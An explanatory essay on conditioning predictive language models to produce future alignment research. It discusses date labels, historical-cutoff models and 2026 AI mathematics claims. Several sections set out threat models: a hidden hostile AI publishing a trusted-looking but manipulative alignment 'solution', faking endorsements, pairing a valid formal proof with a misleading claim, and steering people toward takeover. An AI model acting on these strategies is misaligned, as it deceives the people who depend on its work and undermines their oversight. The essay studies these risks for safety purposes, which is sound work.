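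False labels that a developer adds on purpose would do more harm than accidental ones. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 imaginary articles and labels them 2035 to teach the model how to use future dates. The only documents labelled 2035 in the corpus would be fabrications, and the model would learn to write more of them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to using only genuine labels in training, and to make this as obvious to the model as they can. This is hard to reconcile with a suggestion in their list of open problems, to train a model on its own predictions of the future after a second model has filtered them. Those texts would either need false dates or be identifiable as predictions.

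Users may still put false labels in prompts, as long as those prompts never enter a training corpus with the labels attached. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this is safe if the model has learned to predict only what the developer's collection would contain. If it instead predicts any stream of text that looks like its training data, it may treat falsely labelled prompts as part of that stream. A 2035 label would then be evidence that somebody is prompting it.

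### Whether the model expects its collection to end

The figure of 1 in a million is the product of two estimates. The model might assign a 1% probability to its collection continuing until 2035 and, if it does, a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a document dating from that year. If the first probability were 100%, genuine 2035 labels would be as common as mistaken ones, so a 2035 label would have a 50% chance of being genuine. If the developer also cut the rate of mistakes to 1 in a million, that chance would rise to 99%.

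The result therefore depends heavily on what the model has learned to predict. It might predict whatever a certain method of collecting web pages would return, with the date unknown. An article from 2035 is then possible, and the model has to infer how the world could get from the present to that article. Or it might predict only what the method returned before a fixed day in 2026, in which case no article from 2035 can appear.

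A model of the second kind still has to continue the prompt. If it does not treat the label as a mistake, it may predict text from a different 2026, which Hubinger and colleagues call predicting a counterfactual present. If asked for a complete solution to alignment, it might predict text from a present in which research is further along. This could be useful, but it limits the model to what could plausibly have happened by now.

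Hubinger and colleagues also describe changing what the model treats as the present by editing the corpus. The developer would remove documents that make the desired event implausible, such as recent articles describing alignment as unsolved, so that the prompt no longer contradicts what the model has learned. But the model might infer that documents are missing and start predicting the effects of the developer's filter.

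Their best guess was that the models of 2023 mostly predicted text from an altered version of the present. They expected direct evidence to be hard to get without better tools for examining a model's internal workings. In later tests, base models placed the present at about their training cutoff. This fits the guess but doesn't settle it, because those models had no labels showing that a document came from a later year.

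### Training in chronological order

Developers usually shuffle the corpus, so a model may train on a 2020 news story before one from 2012. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training in chronological order instead. The model would train on Monday's documents before Tuesday's, so it would always be predicting text newer than anything it had already trained on. A prompt asking for next week's news would then resemble its training task.

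*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains why the order of the training data matters. A model that has already read how an event turned out can answer questions about it from memory, and that practice doesn't help with events it hasn't read about. Training in chronological order prevents this if the dates are right.

Its weakness is that the model is trained only on short steps forward in time. A corpus covering 25 years contains over 9,000 one-day steps but only two separate ten-year steps, and training on a ten-year step would mean skipping everything written in between. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this but think a model that reliably predicts a short time ahead could probably repeat the process to reach further. It would write tomorrow's news, then take that as given and write the next day's.

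Errors would accumulate. If each simulated day had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the story implausible, a ten-year simulation would have less than a 3% chance of staying plausible throughout. Even a simulation without errors would provide practice on only one history. *Advancing Event Forecasting* gives the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and may do badly in a downturn.

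Li and Flanigan (2024) tested a more modest version, at a distance of one to two years, in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on summaries of language-processing research papers from 2003 to 2019, used those from 2020 to adjust the settings, and tested it on those from 2021. An additional network tracked how the use of each word had changed from year to year, such as the sharp rise of "pretrain" after 2018, and adjusted the word's probability to match the trend.

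Li and Flanigan measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. GPT-2 trained on all the earlier summaries scored 22.8 on those from 2021, and 21.1 when trained only on the three most recent years. Their best model scored 19.8. A simpler version that tracked only word counts reached 20.2, so most of the improvement came from forecasting how often words would be used. In one summary, the best model described clustering words to find relations between names, which would have looked ordinary several years earlier. Li and Flanigan say that new names and chance discoveries cannot be predicted.

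### Models whose corpus ends in the past

Researchers can check the predictions of a model trained only on text from before 1931 against later events. There are now many such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper presenting a corpus of pre-1918 Polish, lists families of English models with cutoffs for each year from 1999 to 2024, and others with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its average penalty on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events rose after the cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran the same test on several historical models with 2,344 events. The penalties began to rise near each model's cutoff, while those of a modern model stayed flat.

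Liu shows that the penalty depends largely on whether the model's corpus includes the sources behind the test text, so it measures something narrower than knowledge of the future. The test text was an official history of China's last dynasty, compiled after 1913. Relative to a modern model, the penalty for events after 1840 was 38% higher than for events up to 1820. But it had begun to rise decades before the cutoff, because the court chronicles that made up much of the corpus stopped in 1820. When Liu added the later chronicles to the corpus of a smaller model, the increase shrank from 33% to 16%.

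These tests also can't show whether a model is forecasting the future. Even an excellent forecaster in 1930 would have given a low probability to any particular event of 1963. The model's descriptions of a later date are more informative. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, and a second world war as unlikely. That could be an altered 1930 with a new date, but a sincere forecaster in 1930 might have written the same.

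Researchers could separate the two by repeating the comparison of genuine and pretended texts described earlier, on a model with date labels and a 1930 cutoff. If the model was predicting the real 1936, a 1936 label should raise the probability of genuine text from that year more than that of older stories set in it. Errors in the dates would complicate this experiment too, because a model that seemed to predict 1936 might have been trained on text written that year or later. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one contains information about the division of Germany after the war. Levine and colleagues list misdated documents as one way such facts enter the training data.

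### What a later author would know

Even if the label worked perfectly, the user would get a typical document from 2035 at that address. Most posts on an alignment forum in 2035 will probably be comments, questions and ideas that don't work, as they are now. A leading journal's address would bring better authors, but they would be superhuman only in the sense that nine more years of other people's research would let them write things nobody in 2026 could have written.

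The predictor would also have to work out what those nine years of research had found. Levine and colleagues want to test whether historical models can arrive at later inventions, such as the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in his 1936 paper on computable numbers. Even if a model with a 1930 cutoff treated a 1936 label as certainly true, it would still have to invent the Turing machine to write that paper. If it couldn't, it would write something that looked like a 1936 mathematics paper but contained a weaker or false result. So far the historical models have gone only slightly beyond their corpus. After reading a few examples, talkie wrote a correct Python program to decode a simple cipher, but only by changing one plus sign in the encoding program to a minus.

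A user might choose a much later date, such as 2100, to get authors who know far more. The model would then have to make more discoveries, its practice at short steps forward in time would help it less, and the author would be more likely to be an AI, possibly a hostile one.

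## When the likeliest author really is an AI

Every workaround so far has had to overcome a low prior, because no superhuman author had contributed to the corpus. In some fields, superhuman authors now have.

The most likely author changed first in chess. Hubinger and colleagues compare 1990 with 2022, by which time programs had replaced great players as the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game. This could happen without human play getting worse. Suppose the best players produce 1,000 games of a certain quality every year, while programs produce none in 1990 and 10 million in 2022. The chance that humans played such a game falls from certainty to about 1 in 10,000.

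A user who wants strong play can put the name of a leading chess program at the top of the game record. Many genuine records begin that way, so a calibrated predictor should continue with the moves it expects from that program. How good those moves are depends on how much chess the predictor has learned. Tom Shlomi's trick of announcing at the top that White wins works less well, because White may well have won through Black's blunders.

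### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics may have reached the same point within about a year. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that humans had already published, and Weil mistakenly credited them to the model.

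In May 2026 OpenAI shared a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased model had found it during testing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented results on other long-standing problems. In September the company claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

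Mathematicians have so far checked only part of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of an argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, and worries most about the results without a Lean proof.

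The model failed far more often than the release might suggest. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. If the 372 groups of results each answer one of them, the model produced something worth publishing on about 9%. A predictor should therefore expect failure when continuing one of this model's raw attempts, but a probably sound proof when continuing a manuscript that OpenAI chose to release.

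The claim that an AI did the work is hard to check. OpenAI says that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but it has released neither the model nor the prompts. Two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. But Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, so a sceptic now has to doubt several companies.

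### Where an AI author is believable

A machine could plausibly have written a text in almost any field. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints, papers that authors post before peer review, acknowledged some use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. It also found that 6% of the preprints credited AI with a substantial part of the research. A figure for one field is more useful to a predictor than a figure for the whole web, because the prompt's subject and style already narrow down the field. Authors' acknowledgements probably miss some AI use, and they give little information about who wrote which sentence.

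It is much harder to believe that a machine wrote something no human could have. Most machine-written text is ordinary, and even in OpenAI's selection the writing varied widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A predictor given only a heading that credits the text to an AI may write something worse than it would with no heading.

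A user in late 2026 who wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would do better to credit the paper to a current AI model than to date it 2100, because such models now settle open conjectures. But anyone can ask a chatbot for a proof and post the result. If people post 200 unsound machine proofs of famous conjectures for every sound one, a predictor given the new heading would write a sound proof about 0.5% of the time. That may be enough, because a user who drew 500 samples, all in Lean, would have a 92% chance of getting at least one sound proof, and software could identify it. This assumes that the predictor can work out a proof when it imitates an AI that found one.

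A model may be slow to adjust when the prior has changed. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the October results. By her account in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, the model dismissed at least one of the most prominent as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite before experts had audited it. It may have been right, but almost every such claim in text from before 2026 was false, so it might well have said the same about a sound result, much as Gemini rejected the true date.

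On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the 1,147-page proof remains private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Readers can weigh that claim against the company's earlier proofs. There is no such track record in alignment, and no agreed test that a solution would have to pass. A heading that credits an alignment textbook to an AI makes the authorship more believable, but the textbook's solution remains about as doubtful as before.

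### Which AI the predictor would write as

A predictor that attributes a prompt to an AI still has to infer which AI wrote it and what goals that AI has. In an early and harmless case, Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article that ended by crediting itself to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name directly under the heading, before any of the article, the model answered "Sophia". Its prediction of the author may have changed after several paragraphs of its own prose. It may also have had a habit of calling itself an AI, since OpenAI had tuned it on human feedback. The same prompt later produced different text.

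Prompting for a complete solution to alignment is more worrying, because a hostile AI would have a motive to publish one that people would trust and build on. Hubinger and colleagues add that if such an AI knows people once asked predictors for future research, it can publish work designed to manipulate those people when a predictor shows it to them.

The predictor does not need superhuman ability, or any example of a hostile AI in its corpus, to imitate one dangerously. It only has to understand that a hostile AI might exist. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to act exactly as a hostile superintelligence would. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human, and several hundred such researchers could be a serious threat.

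The participant who suggested the textbook dated 2067 thought this unlikely. They argued that in few futures where AI destroys the world would the academic publisher Elsevier still be bringing out malicious books on AI safety. That is a good argument if the AI has already taken over, but an AI that still needed people's cooperation would have good reason to keep publishers running.

### The threshold set by a hidden AI

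Suppose a prompt presents a complete solution to alignment, published this year. Assume a 1 in a million chance that human researchers produced one in that time, and the same chance that a hostile AI already exists in secret and would publish something that passes for one. Hoaxes and jokes are much more common, so assume a 1 in 1,000 chance for those. A predictor using these figures writes as a hoaxer or joker 99.8% of the time, as the researchers about 1 time in 1,000, and as the hidden AI equally often.

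The predictor's inference that the author is an imitator has been an obstacle until now, but here it protects the user. If a user found evidence that ruled out every hoaxer and joker, and that the other two authors were equally likely to supply, there would be an even chance that the text was a hostile AI's work.

More supporting evidence can make a human author less likely relative to a hidden AI. Each further demand, such as a shorter deadline or another ten endorsements from real researchers, lowers the probability that humans could have met them all. An AI able to fake one endorsement can probably fake the rest, so the probability of a hidden AI barely changes. If that probability stays at 1 in a million while the human explanation falls to 1 in a billion, the hidden AI becomes 1,000 times as likely as the human explanation.

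Hubinger and colleagues expect the output to come from a hidden AI if a user conditions on anything less probable than that AI's existence. They assume that the AI knows what users will ask for and can arrange for it to appear, so that only its existence is in doubt. The 1 in a million above could be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI exists, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would publish a solution. On their assumption the second factor is close to 1, which makes the AI about 1,000 times as likely as the researchers to be the author. They also think the AI could be quite likely to exist by the time anyone has a predictor this powerful, if only because nobody can be sure what other laboratories are doing.

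One participant in a forum discussion explained the floor with ten coins on a table, all showing heads. Luck produces this once in 1,024 tries, so if there is even a 1% chance that somebody laid the coins out on purpose, that explanation is about ten times as likely as luck. The participant also noted that improbability alone does not make a hidden AI more likely. A prompt listing a month's wet and dry days might describe a pattern with a 1 in a billion chance, but a hidden AI explains that pattern no better than ordinary weather does. The floor applies to things that somebody would want to arrange, such as a celebrated solution to alignment.

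Drawing more samples raises the chance of getting one from a rare useful author, but also the chance of getting one from a dangerous author. If 1 sample in 1,000 comes from a hostile AI, a user who reads 1,000 should expect one of them to be hostile. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception, in which people are unsure whether a hostile AI is the author but the predictor puts the probability at either 0 or 1. Then either all the samples come from such an AI or none do, and reading more of them adds no risk.

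### Wentworth's window

Prompting for text from a later date gives human researchers more time, but it also gives a hostile AI more time to appear. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, illustrated the problem using a prompt for one of his own posts, dated 2050. By then he might be an old researcher repeating the same ideas, and the predictor could easily write a post that nobody needs. A useful post would contain things nobody has worked out yet, so the predictor would have to go far beyond its corpus.

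A predictor that can work out what Wentworth would really write in 2050 may also work out what else will have happened by then. If AI is on course to take over before 2050, a good enough predictor will foresee it and write what a superhuman AI would publish under Wentworth's name. That text would presumably be designed to bring the takeover about. A weaker predictor writes what one of today's readers would imagine him saying in 2050. The useful predictors lie between these two, and Wentworth does not know how wide that range is, or whether it is wide enough to be of any use.

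Near dates are safer. Suppose a predictor in 2026 assigns a 3% chance to an AI takeover each year. It then gives a 97% chance that humans still control what appears under their names in 2027, but only a 48% chance for 2050. However, one year of research produces much less that is new than 24 years would.

A model can go well beyond published mathematics without forecasting anything about the world, because a proof does not depend on events. OpenAI obtained its 2026 mathematical results by giving a system problems to solve, and did not need to ask for a paper from a later decade. This suggests that the window may be wider for subjects that do not depend on events. Alignment research is probably a harder case, since much of it concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet.

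A reader objected that Wentworth's argument makes sense only if disaster is nearly certain. Wentworth replied that the predictor's certainty is what matters. People may have no firm view about whether AI will take over, but a predictor capable enough to be useful is likely to predict one outcome with confidence. Still, if a superhuman predictor arrived next month and nobody could delay its release, he would want its user to ask it for alignment research, starting with work dated in the near future and reading the results before going further.

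### Reading only what a machine can check

One response is to accept that the author may be hostile and read only proofs that software has verified. A sound checker should not pass a proof of a false theorem, whoever wrote it.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release shows a gap in this defence. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Nobody has suggested that the mismatch was deliberate, but a hostile author could create one by attaching a valid formal proof of one statement to a persuasive text about another.

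So people still have to compare the formal statement with the claim. For some results this is manageable. OpenAI also says that its model has disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain search problems. Inc. Russia reports that the company published the text with a Lean version, and that three specialists will check it, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. They know exactly what the formal statement should be. No one can yet state with similar precision that an AI system is safe, and Hubinger and colleagues note that people can verify almost none of the things they would want from a powerful AI. For planning purposes, they assume that reading a hostile superintelligence's predicted output is always fatal. That assumption is very cautious, and a proof that has passed a checker seems the most likely exception.

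### Predicting only the past

The probability of a hidden AI depends on the date. A predictor whose corpus ends in 1930, as talkie's does, has almost no reason to think that a hostile AI was already at work. Hubinger and colleagues consider training a model only on older data and asking it about the years between the end of that data and the present. If the model really is confined to the past, this greatly lowers the minimum probability it assigns to a hidden AI.

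It also discards most of the text that makes models capable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could now collect a corpus large enough to remain useful for years.

A developer could instead train a model on all available text and ask it about a past that did not happen, such as a nuclear war in 2020. If the training data runs to 2022, it will show that there was no such war, so the model may treat the text as a novelist's fiction or as a record that a hostile superhuman AI has tampered with. Even a neural network trained only on text up to 1930 could in principle infer from its own existence that people later built machines able to run it, and might then make every history it writes lead to advanced computers.

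### Removing AI text from the corpus

Developers could also keep recent text but remove everything an AI wrote. The model would learn about AI systems from what people say about them, but would never see a document written by one. Hubinger and colleagues hope that it might then learn that AI writing does not get into its corpus, and stop predicting AI authors.

The filter would have to be nearly perfect, because a single AI document in the corpus is evidence against that conclusion. Suppose AI wrote a quarter of the documents, and the filter catches 80% of those, roughly Claude Opus 5.5's rate on AI write-ups of human ideas, without discarding any human work. AI text would still make up about 6% of what remains. A hostile AI could also persuade a human to write what it wants, and the filter would keep the result because a human wrote it.

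Even a perfect filter for AI-written work has a drawback. If a developer removes every game by a chess program, the strongest games left are by human champions, and naming a program in the prompt no longer leads to better play. Removing the machine proofs from a mathematics corpus would likewise make the predictor assign a low probability to a superhuman author again, and it would go back to predicting what an imitator would write.

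### Conditioning on fewer or safer AIs

A prompt could describe a world in which nobody can build a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to carry on. The event has to be more likely than a hidden AI, but it doesn't have to be desirable.

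The chance that a hidden AI could have faked the prompt limits how unlikely a scenario the user can ask for. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to such an AI and a 1 in 200 chance to a suitable war. The war alone is more likely than the hidden AI. But if the survivors have only a 1 in 100 chance of solving alignment, the war and the solution together have a chance of 1 in 20,000, and the hidden AI is 20 times as likely. The predictor also uses its own probabilities, and it may model international politics better than the user does and put the war at 1 in a million. Hubinger and colleagues think a user could check this by asking for the predictor's probabilities when the prompt concerns the future, but that checking would be much harder when it describes an altered present.

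Wentworth also noticed that if the predictor gives humanity only a one in a million chance of avoiding an AI takeover, the worlds without one are mostly freak cases, such as one where an asteroid has hit the Earth and nobody publishes research afterward. Another participant in that discussion proposed a milder condition, in which ordinary weather on polling days lowers turnout in key districts and voters elect politicians who regulate AI strictly. Each day's weather would be plausible, but the same participant conceded that the predictor might suspect an AI of controlling it. If a typed prompt describes a nuclear war, the predictor may take the text for fiction, because nuclear war is a familiar subject for novels.

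The alternative is to allow powerful AIs and make safe ones more likely, for example by describing a world in which all the major laboratories have adopted a particular safety method. Someone who knew a method that worked could simply use it, but Hubinger and colleagues see a possible advantage in the prompt, which can also describe more testing and cooperation between laboratories than really exist. The prompt could quote announcements that a technique works without explaining the technique. These should raise the predictor's confidence if it is unsure about the technique. If it knows that the technique fails, they become evidence that the laboratories are mistaken or being manipulated. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore use this condition mainly as a backstop, in case a prompt meant to exclude AI authors fails, and they do not think anyone yet has a good enough method to name in it.

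## Asking for human authors in better conditions

A user can avoid rare or dangerous authors by asking for one who appears often in the corpus, such as a working alignment researcher. Nearly every post under a well-known researcher's name on a research forum is really by that person, so a calibrated predictor has little reason to suspect an imitator. This alone only produces work the researcher could have written anyway, though faster and in as many copies as the user can pay for. To get more than that, the prompt has to give the researcher conditions that real researchers lack, such as decades without interruption.

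Wentworth considers this the best of the simple proposals for solving alignment, because the predicted researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have. In his ideal version, a computer simulates the researchers in detail, in a quiet and stable environment, for a long time. In the version people usually have in mind, a language model predicts what the researchers will write. Whoever runs the simulation has left out any AI takeover, but the predicted researchers live in whatever world the predictor rates as the most likely source of the text.

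### Thirty undisturbed years

A commenter asked Wentworth why anyone should prompt for a post from 2050 when the prompt could introduce a researcher who has worked for 30 years in a stable environment that suits research. The commenter added that much fiction is set in worlds unlike ours, so models have plenty of such text to learn from. Wentworth replied that people in our world wrote all of it. The user wants what somebody in a safer world would really write, but would get what a forum member today imagines that person writing.

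The commenter thought better prompting could close this gap. Given the line "A lesswrong post from a researcher in 2050:", a model might continue it as a story, or as an ordinary forum post that extends current research trends to 2050. Enough further text should lead it to treat the line as a forum post.

Wentworth agreed about the date, since the forum posts in a corpus span many years and a model could learn how they change. But every document in the corpus comes from one world, so a model has no examples of how writing differs between worlds where AI takes over and worlds where it doesn't. He concluded that no prompt a user could find would produce writing from a safer world. He allowed one exception, a program that specifies a simulation of researchers in a safe place, but anyone who could write the program would not need the predictor.

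The commenter is right about working conditions, which vary a great deal within our world. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993, while many other mathematicians write papers between lectures and committee meetings. A predictor can learn from such cases how years of concentration affect research.

Nobody has worked on aligning modern AI for thirty years, so if the predictor dates the text to 2026, a claim of thirty years of alignment research is false and the most likely author is an imitator. If it dates the text to fit the claim, the date must be the 2040s or later, and Wentworth is right that what AI has done by then matters. However, his conclusion that no prompt can reach a safe world assumes that the predictor is confident of a takeover. If it is unsure, it also gives some probability to safe futures,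 and a believable late date would sometimes lead to one of them.

The prompt also leaves the predictor to do the 30 years of work. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose imagines a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strikes the Earth. He expects a powerful model to infer how society would have changed by then and how long before impact the broadcast would air. A careful screenwriter could infer the same things from common knowledge. But the 30-year researcher's post is useful only if it contains discoveries nobody has made yet, and mentioning a quiet office in the prompt does not help the predictor make them.

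### Measuring improbability in bits

Wentworth uses bits to measure how much a user is asking for. The number of bits is how many times you have to halve 1 to reach an outcome's probability. A 1-in-32 outcome takes 5 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The bits for independent conditions add up, because their probabilities multiply.

In Wentworth's example, a predictor assigns humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, so making survival likely takes 5 bits from some source. He argues that predicted human research can supply only a few bits, because a predictor that gives humans a low chance of success will mostly predict failed research or the writing of a hostile AI. The method therefore works best when people are already close to solving the problem. He also calls the number of bits a direct measure of how far a model has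 to go beyond its training data.

One reader disputed that last claim with the earlier example of a month's wet and dry days. Such a record contains about 30 bits of information, but a predictor needs no special ability to continue from it. Conversely, a researcher might have a 1-in-32 chance of proving a certain theorem this year, which is only 5 bits, but a predictor would have to find the proof to write it out.

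Another participant suggested that Wentworth was only talking about how much the world needs to change. The reader who gave the weather example doubted this because Wentworth had used the phrase "direct measure". Either way, a user has to consider both how improbable the prompt is and how much new work the predictor would have to do.

Each improbable condition a user asks for makes human authors less likely relative to a hidden AI. Suppose the predictor gives a 1-in-a-million chance, or 20 bits, to a hostile AI that already exists and would fake the requested text. A user asks for a team with a year free of teaching (3 bits), generous funding (2 bits) and an agreement to work on the problem the user considers most important (4 bits). These conditions add up to 9 bits, so human authors are still about 2,000 times as likely as the AI. If the user also asks for a complete solution to alignment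 by the end of the year, and that adds another 20 bits, the AI becomes about 500 times as likely as the humans.

### Mild requests, made separately

Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) describes a plan that uses only mild conditions, all of them on the time after the corpus ends. His earlier plan involved a two-thousand-year history that never happened, and a real model might be unable to follow it. For example, a model asked about a world without an industrial revolution might still mention aeroplanes, because its corpus is full of them.

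The user first asks for the contents of an alignment forum five years from now. In other runs, the user adds that researchers spent more of those years on the questions the user thinks most important. The user can also ask for a post in which future researchers explain what they wish they had done instead. Such a post could be valuable even if the researchers had solved nothing, because it might save people years of work on a mistaken approach.

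Jermyn thought the risk of getting a hostile AI's work would be small over five years, but that depends on the predictor. If the predictor assigns a 0.1% chance to an AI takeover each year, the five-year risk is 0.5%. At the 3% a year assumed earlier, it is 14%. Jermyn was also writing in 2022, when few researchers used AI in their work. A forum post from 2031 would be much less likely to be written entirely by humans.

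Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest asking the predictor how best to use a predictor. Humans are more likely to make progress on that than to solve alignment, so a human author is more believable. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the predicted researchers might say they know of no safe way to use one. A developer that had built its plans around predictors would then have wasted whatever lead it had over its competitors.

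### Serial and parallel runs

Jermyn's requests can all run at the same time. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend parallel runs, with each one predicting a short period and working on one part of a larger problem. A user might be tempted to run them one after another instead, pasting five years of predicted research into the next prompt as work that exists today and asking for five more.

Suppose human researchers have a 1-in-100 chance of making the progress in each five-year batch. Ten parallel runs are ten separate requests, each with a 1-in-100 chance. But a prompt that contains two batches and asks for a third describes something with a 1-in-a-million chance, the same as the hidden AI above. With a fourth batch, the AI is 100 times as likely to be the author as the human researchers are. Even this overstates the humans' chances, because the pasted batches would have had to appear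 overnight. Jermyn, like Hubinger and colleagues, objects to feeding results back. Parallel runs avoid this problem because each can stay above the threshold.

Parallel runs can replace serial ones only when a problem divides into parts. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested a link between Fermat's Last Theorem and a conjecture about elliptic curves, and in 1986 Ken Ribet proved the link. Wiles began his seven years of work when he heard of Ribet's result. A hundred copies of Wiles working separately in 1980 would not have had that result to start from. Jermyn does not know whether alignment is a broad problem or a deep one like this. If it is deep, he thinks users need longer periods without advanced AI and would have to put conditions on the world to get them.

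In one scenario Jermyn suggests, the United States bans the export of AI chip designs. He considers this believable because the country has often adopted protectionist policies. Manufacturers would have to build new factories, which might delay advanced AI by a few years. In another, a religion that finds dignity only in human work turns people away from AI research. Jermyn stresses that the delay has to come first, because if the prompt starts with several unlikely changes in human values that all point the same way, the best explanation is that an AI is manipulating people. He suggests moving ahead in small steps, perhaps a month at a time, and looking for a likely path at each one.

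### The researcher who restarts every day

A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed a way to get a long chain of thought out of a short period. The predicted researcher works for a day and writes notes. The next run begins at the same date, and the researcher wakes up to find the notes but doesn't remember writing them. He reads them, works for another day and adds more. The starting date moves forward only as fast as the real date does.

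A predictor that follows this procedure never has to forecast 2050, so a later AI takeover can't affect the text. The remaining risk is that a hostile AI takes over during the short period the predictor keeps repeating. The commenter added that the system could occasionally check that its predictions were still accurate by asking the real researcher what he would do.

However, this also feeds the predictor's outputs back to it. After 250 restarts, the researcher finds a year's work on his desk that was not there the night before. The predictor may infer that an AI wrote the notes or, if the prompt is typed, that the text is a novel about memory loss. Hubinger and colleagues add that predicted people may notice that their situation makes no sense. They imagine someone running a company by repeatedly predicting an interview with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might realise what his answers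 were for and conclude that he was in a simulation, and nobody knows how he would then behave. A researcher who finds a year's notes in his own handwriting would have good reason to suspect the same.

The commenter probably had in mind a system trained on this procedure, which would avoid part of the difficulty. If the real researcher sometimes receives the notes and responds to them, the predictor learns that receiving such notes is ordinary. But it also learns that a machine wrote the notes. Hubinger and colleagues expect that training a model on its own outputs will make it more likely to predict AI authors, and they are pessimistic about such schemes for predictive models.

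A simpler kind of serial work is for the author to reason step by step within a single text. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this makes a careful author more likely than a careless one, and it divides a hard prediction into easier ones, so the model can do more computation before it reaches an answer. A claim that the author has 30 years' experience does not provide this extra computation.

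A human author, even in better conditions, divides a problem into pieces that humans find easy, and these may not be the pieces the model finds easy. A user could ask for a human with the model's strengths and weaknesses, but that description fits an AI better than a person. The user could also ask for a human who plans the work for an AI to carry out. This keeps the author human but implies that capable AI systems exist in the author's world.

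Help from other people is easier to believe than help from a predictor. Any realistic researcher five years from now will want to consult an AI, perhaps the same predictor that is writing the text. The predictor would then have to predict its own answers, and Jermyn worries that it might choose self-fulfilling ones. A prompt that says nobody uses such models is improbable enough to suggest a hidden AI. Jermyn thinks the user can safely read one answer and use it to decide what to ask next, since nobody in the predicted text is consulting the predictor. The user would have to keep the earlier results out of the new prompt to avoid the problem of serial runs.

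### Asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues advise users never to ask for more than the model can do. If a model can write only as well as a good graduate student, a prompt for the work of a brilliant team will produce at most that student's best attempt. The more ambitious prompt also raises the probability the model assigns to an AI author, so the user takes on extra risk for no benefit.

One suggestion is to list prompts from most to least likely and test the results at each step. A list might start with a competent researcher's post from this month, then move to a leading researcher with a free year, a team with a free year and the same team with five years. The user stops when the results stop improving. Since a forger's textbook can look better than an honest amateur's, the test should use questions whose answers the user can check. Drawing 1,000 samples and keeping the best is another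 way to get about 10 bits of improvement, if somebody can tell which sample is best.

Hubinger and colleagues say this method can achieve at most what any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a user asks for something that no conceivable human society could do, the predictor is almost certain to conclude that an AI did it. They therefore don't regard the method as a solution for AI systems of unlimited ability. They hope that the first models powerful enough to transform society will be useful without exceeding this limit, and that people can use those models to align the next ones.

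One critic of their paper argued that the restriction would make matters worse. Suppose developers could train a model by the usual methods to speed up safety research tenfold. If they only let it predict humans, they might need a model two generations later to get the same benefit, and that model would be much more dangerous. A supporter of the approach agreed that larger models are riskier but expected developers to build them anyway. The supporter also thought the usual methods would become riskier as models grew more capable, because a model might learn to deceive its trainers.

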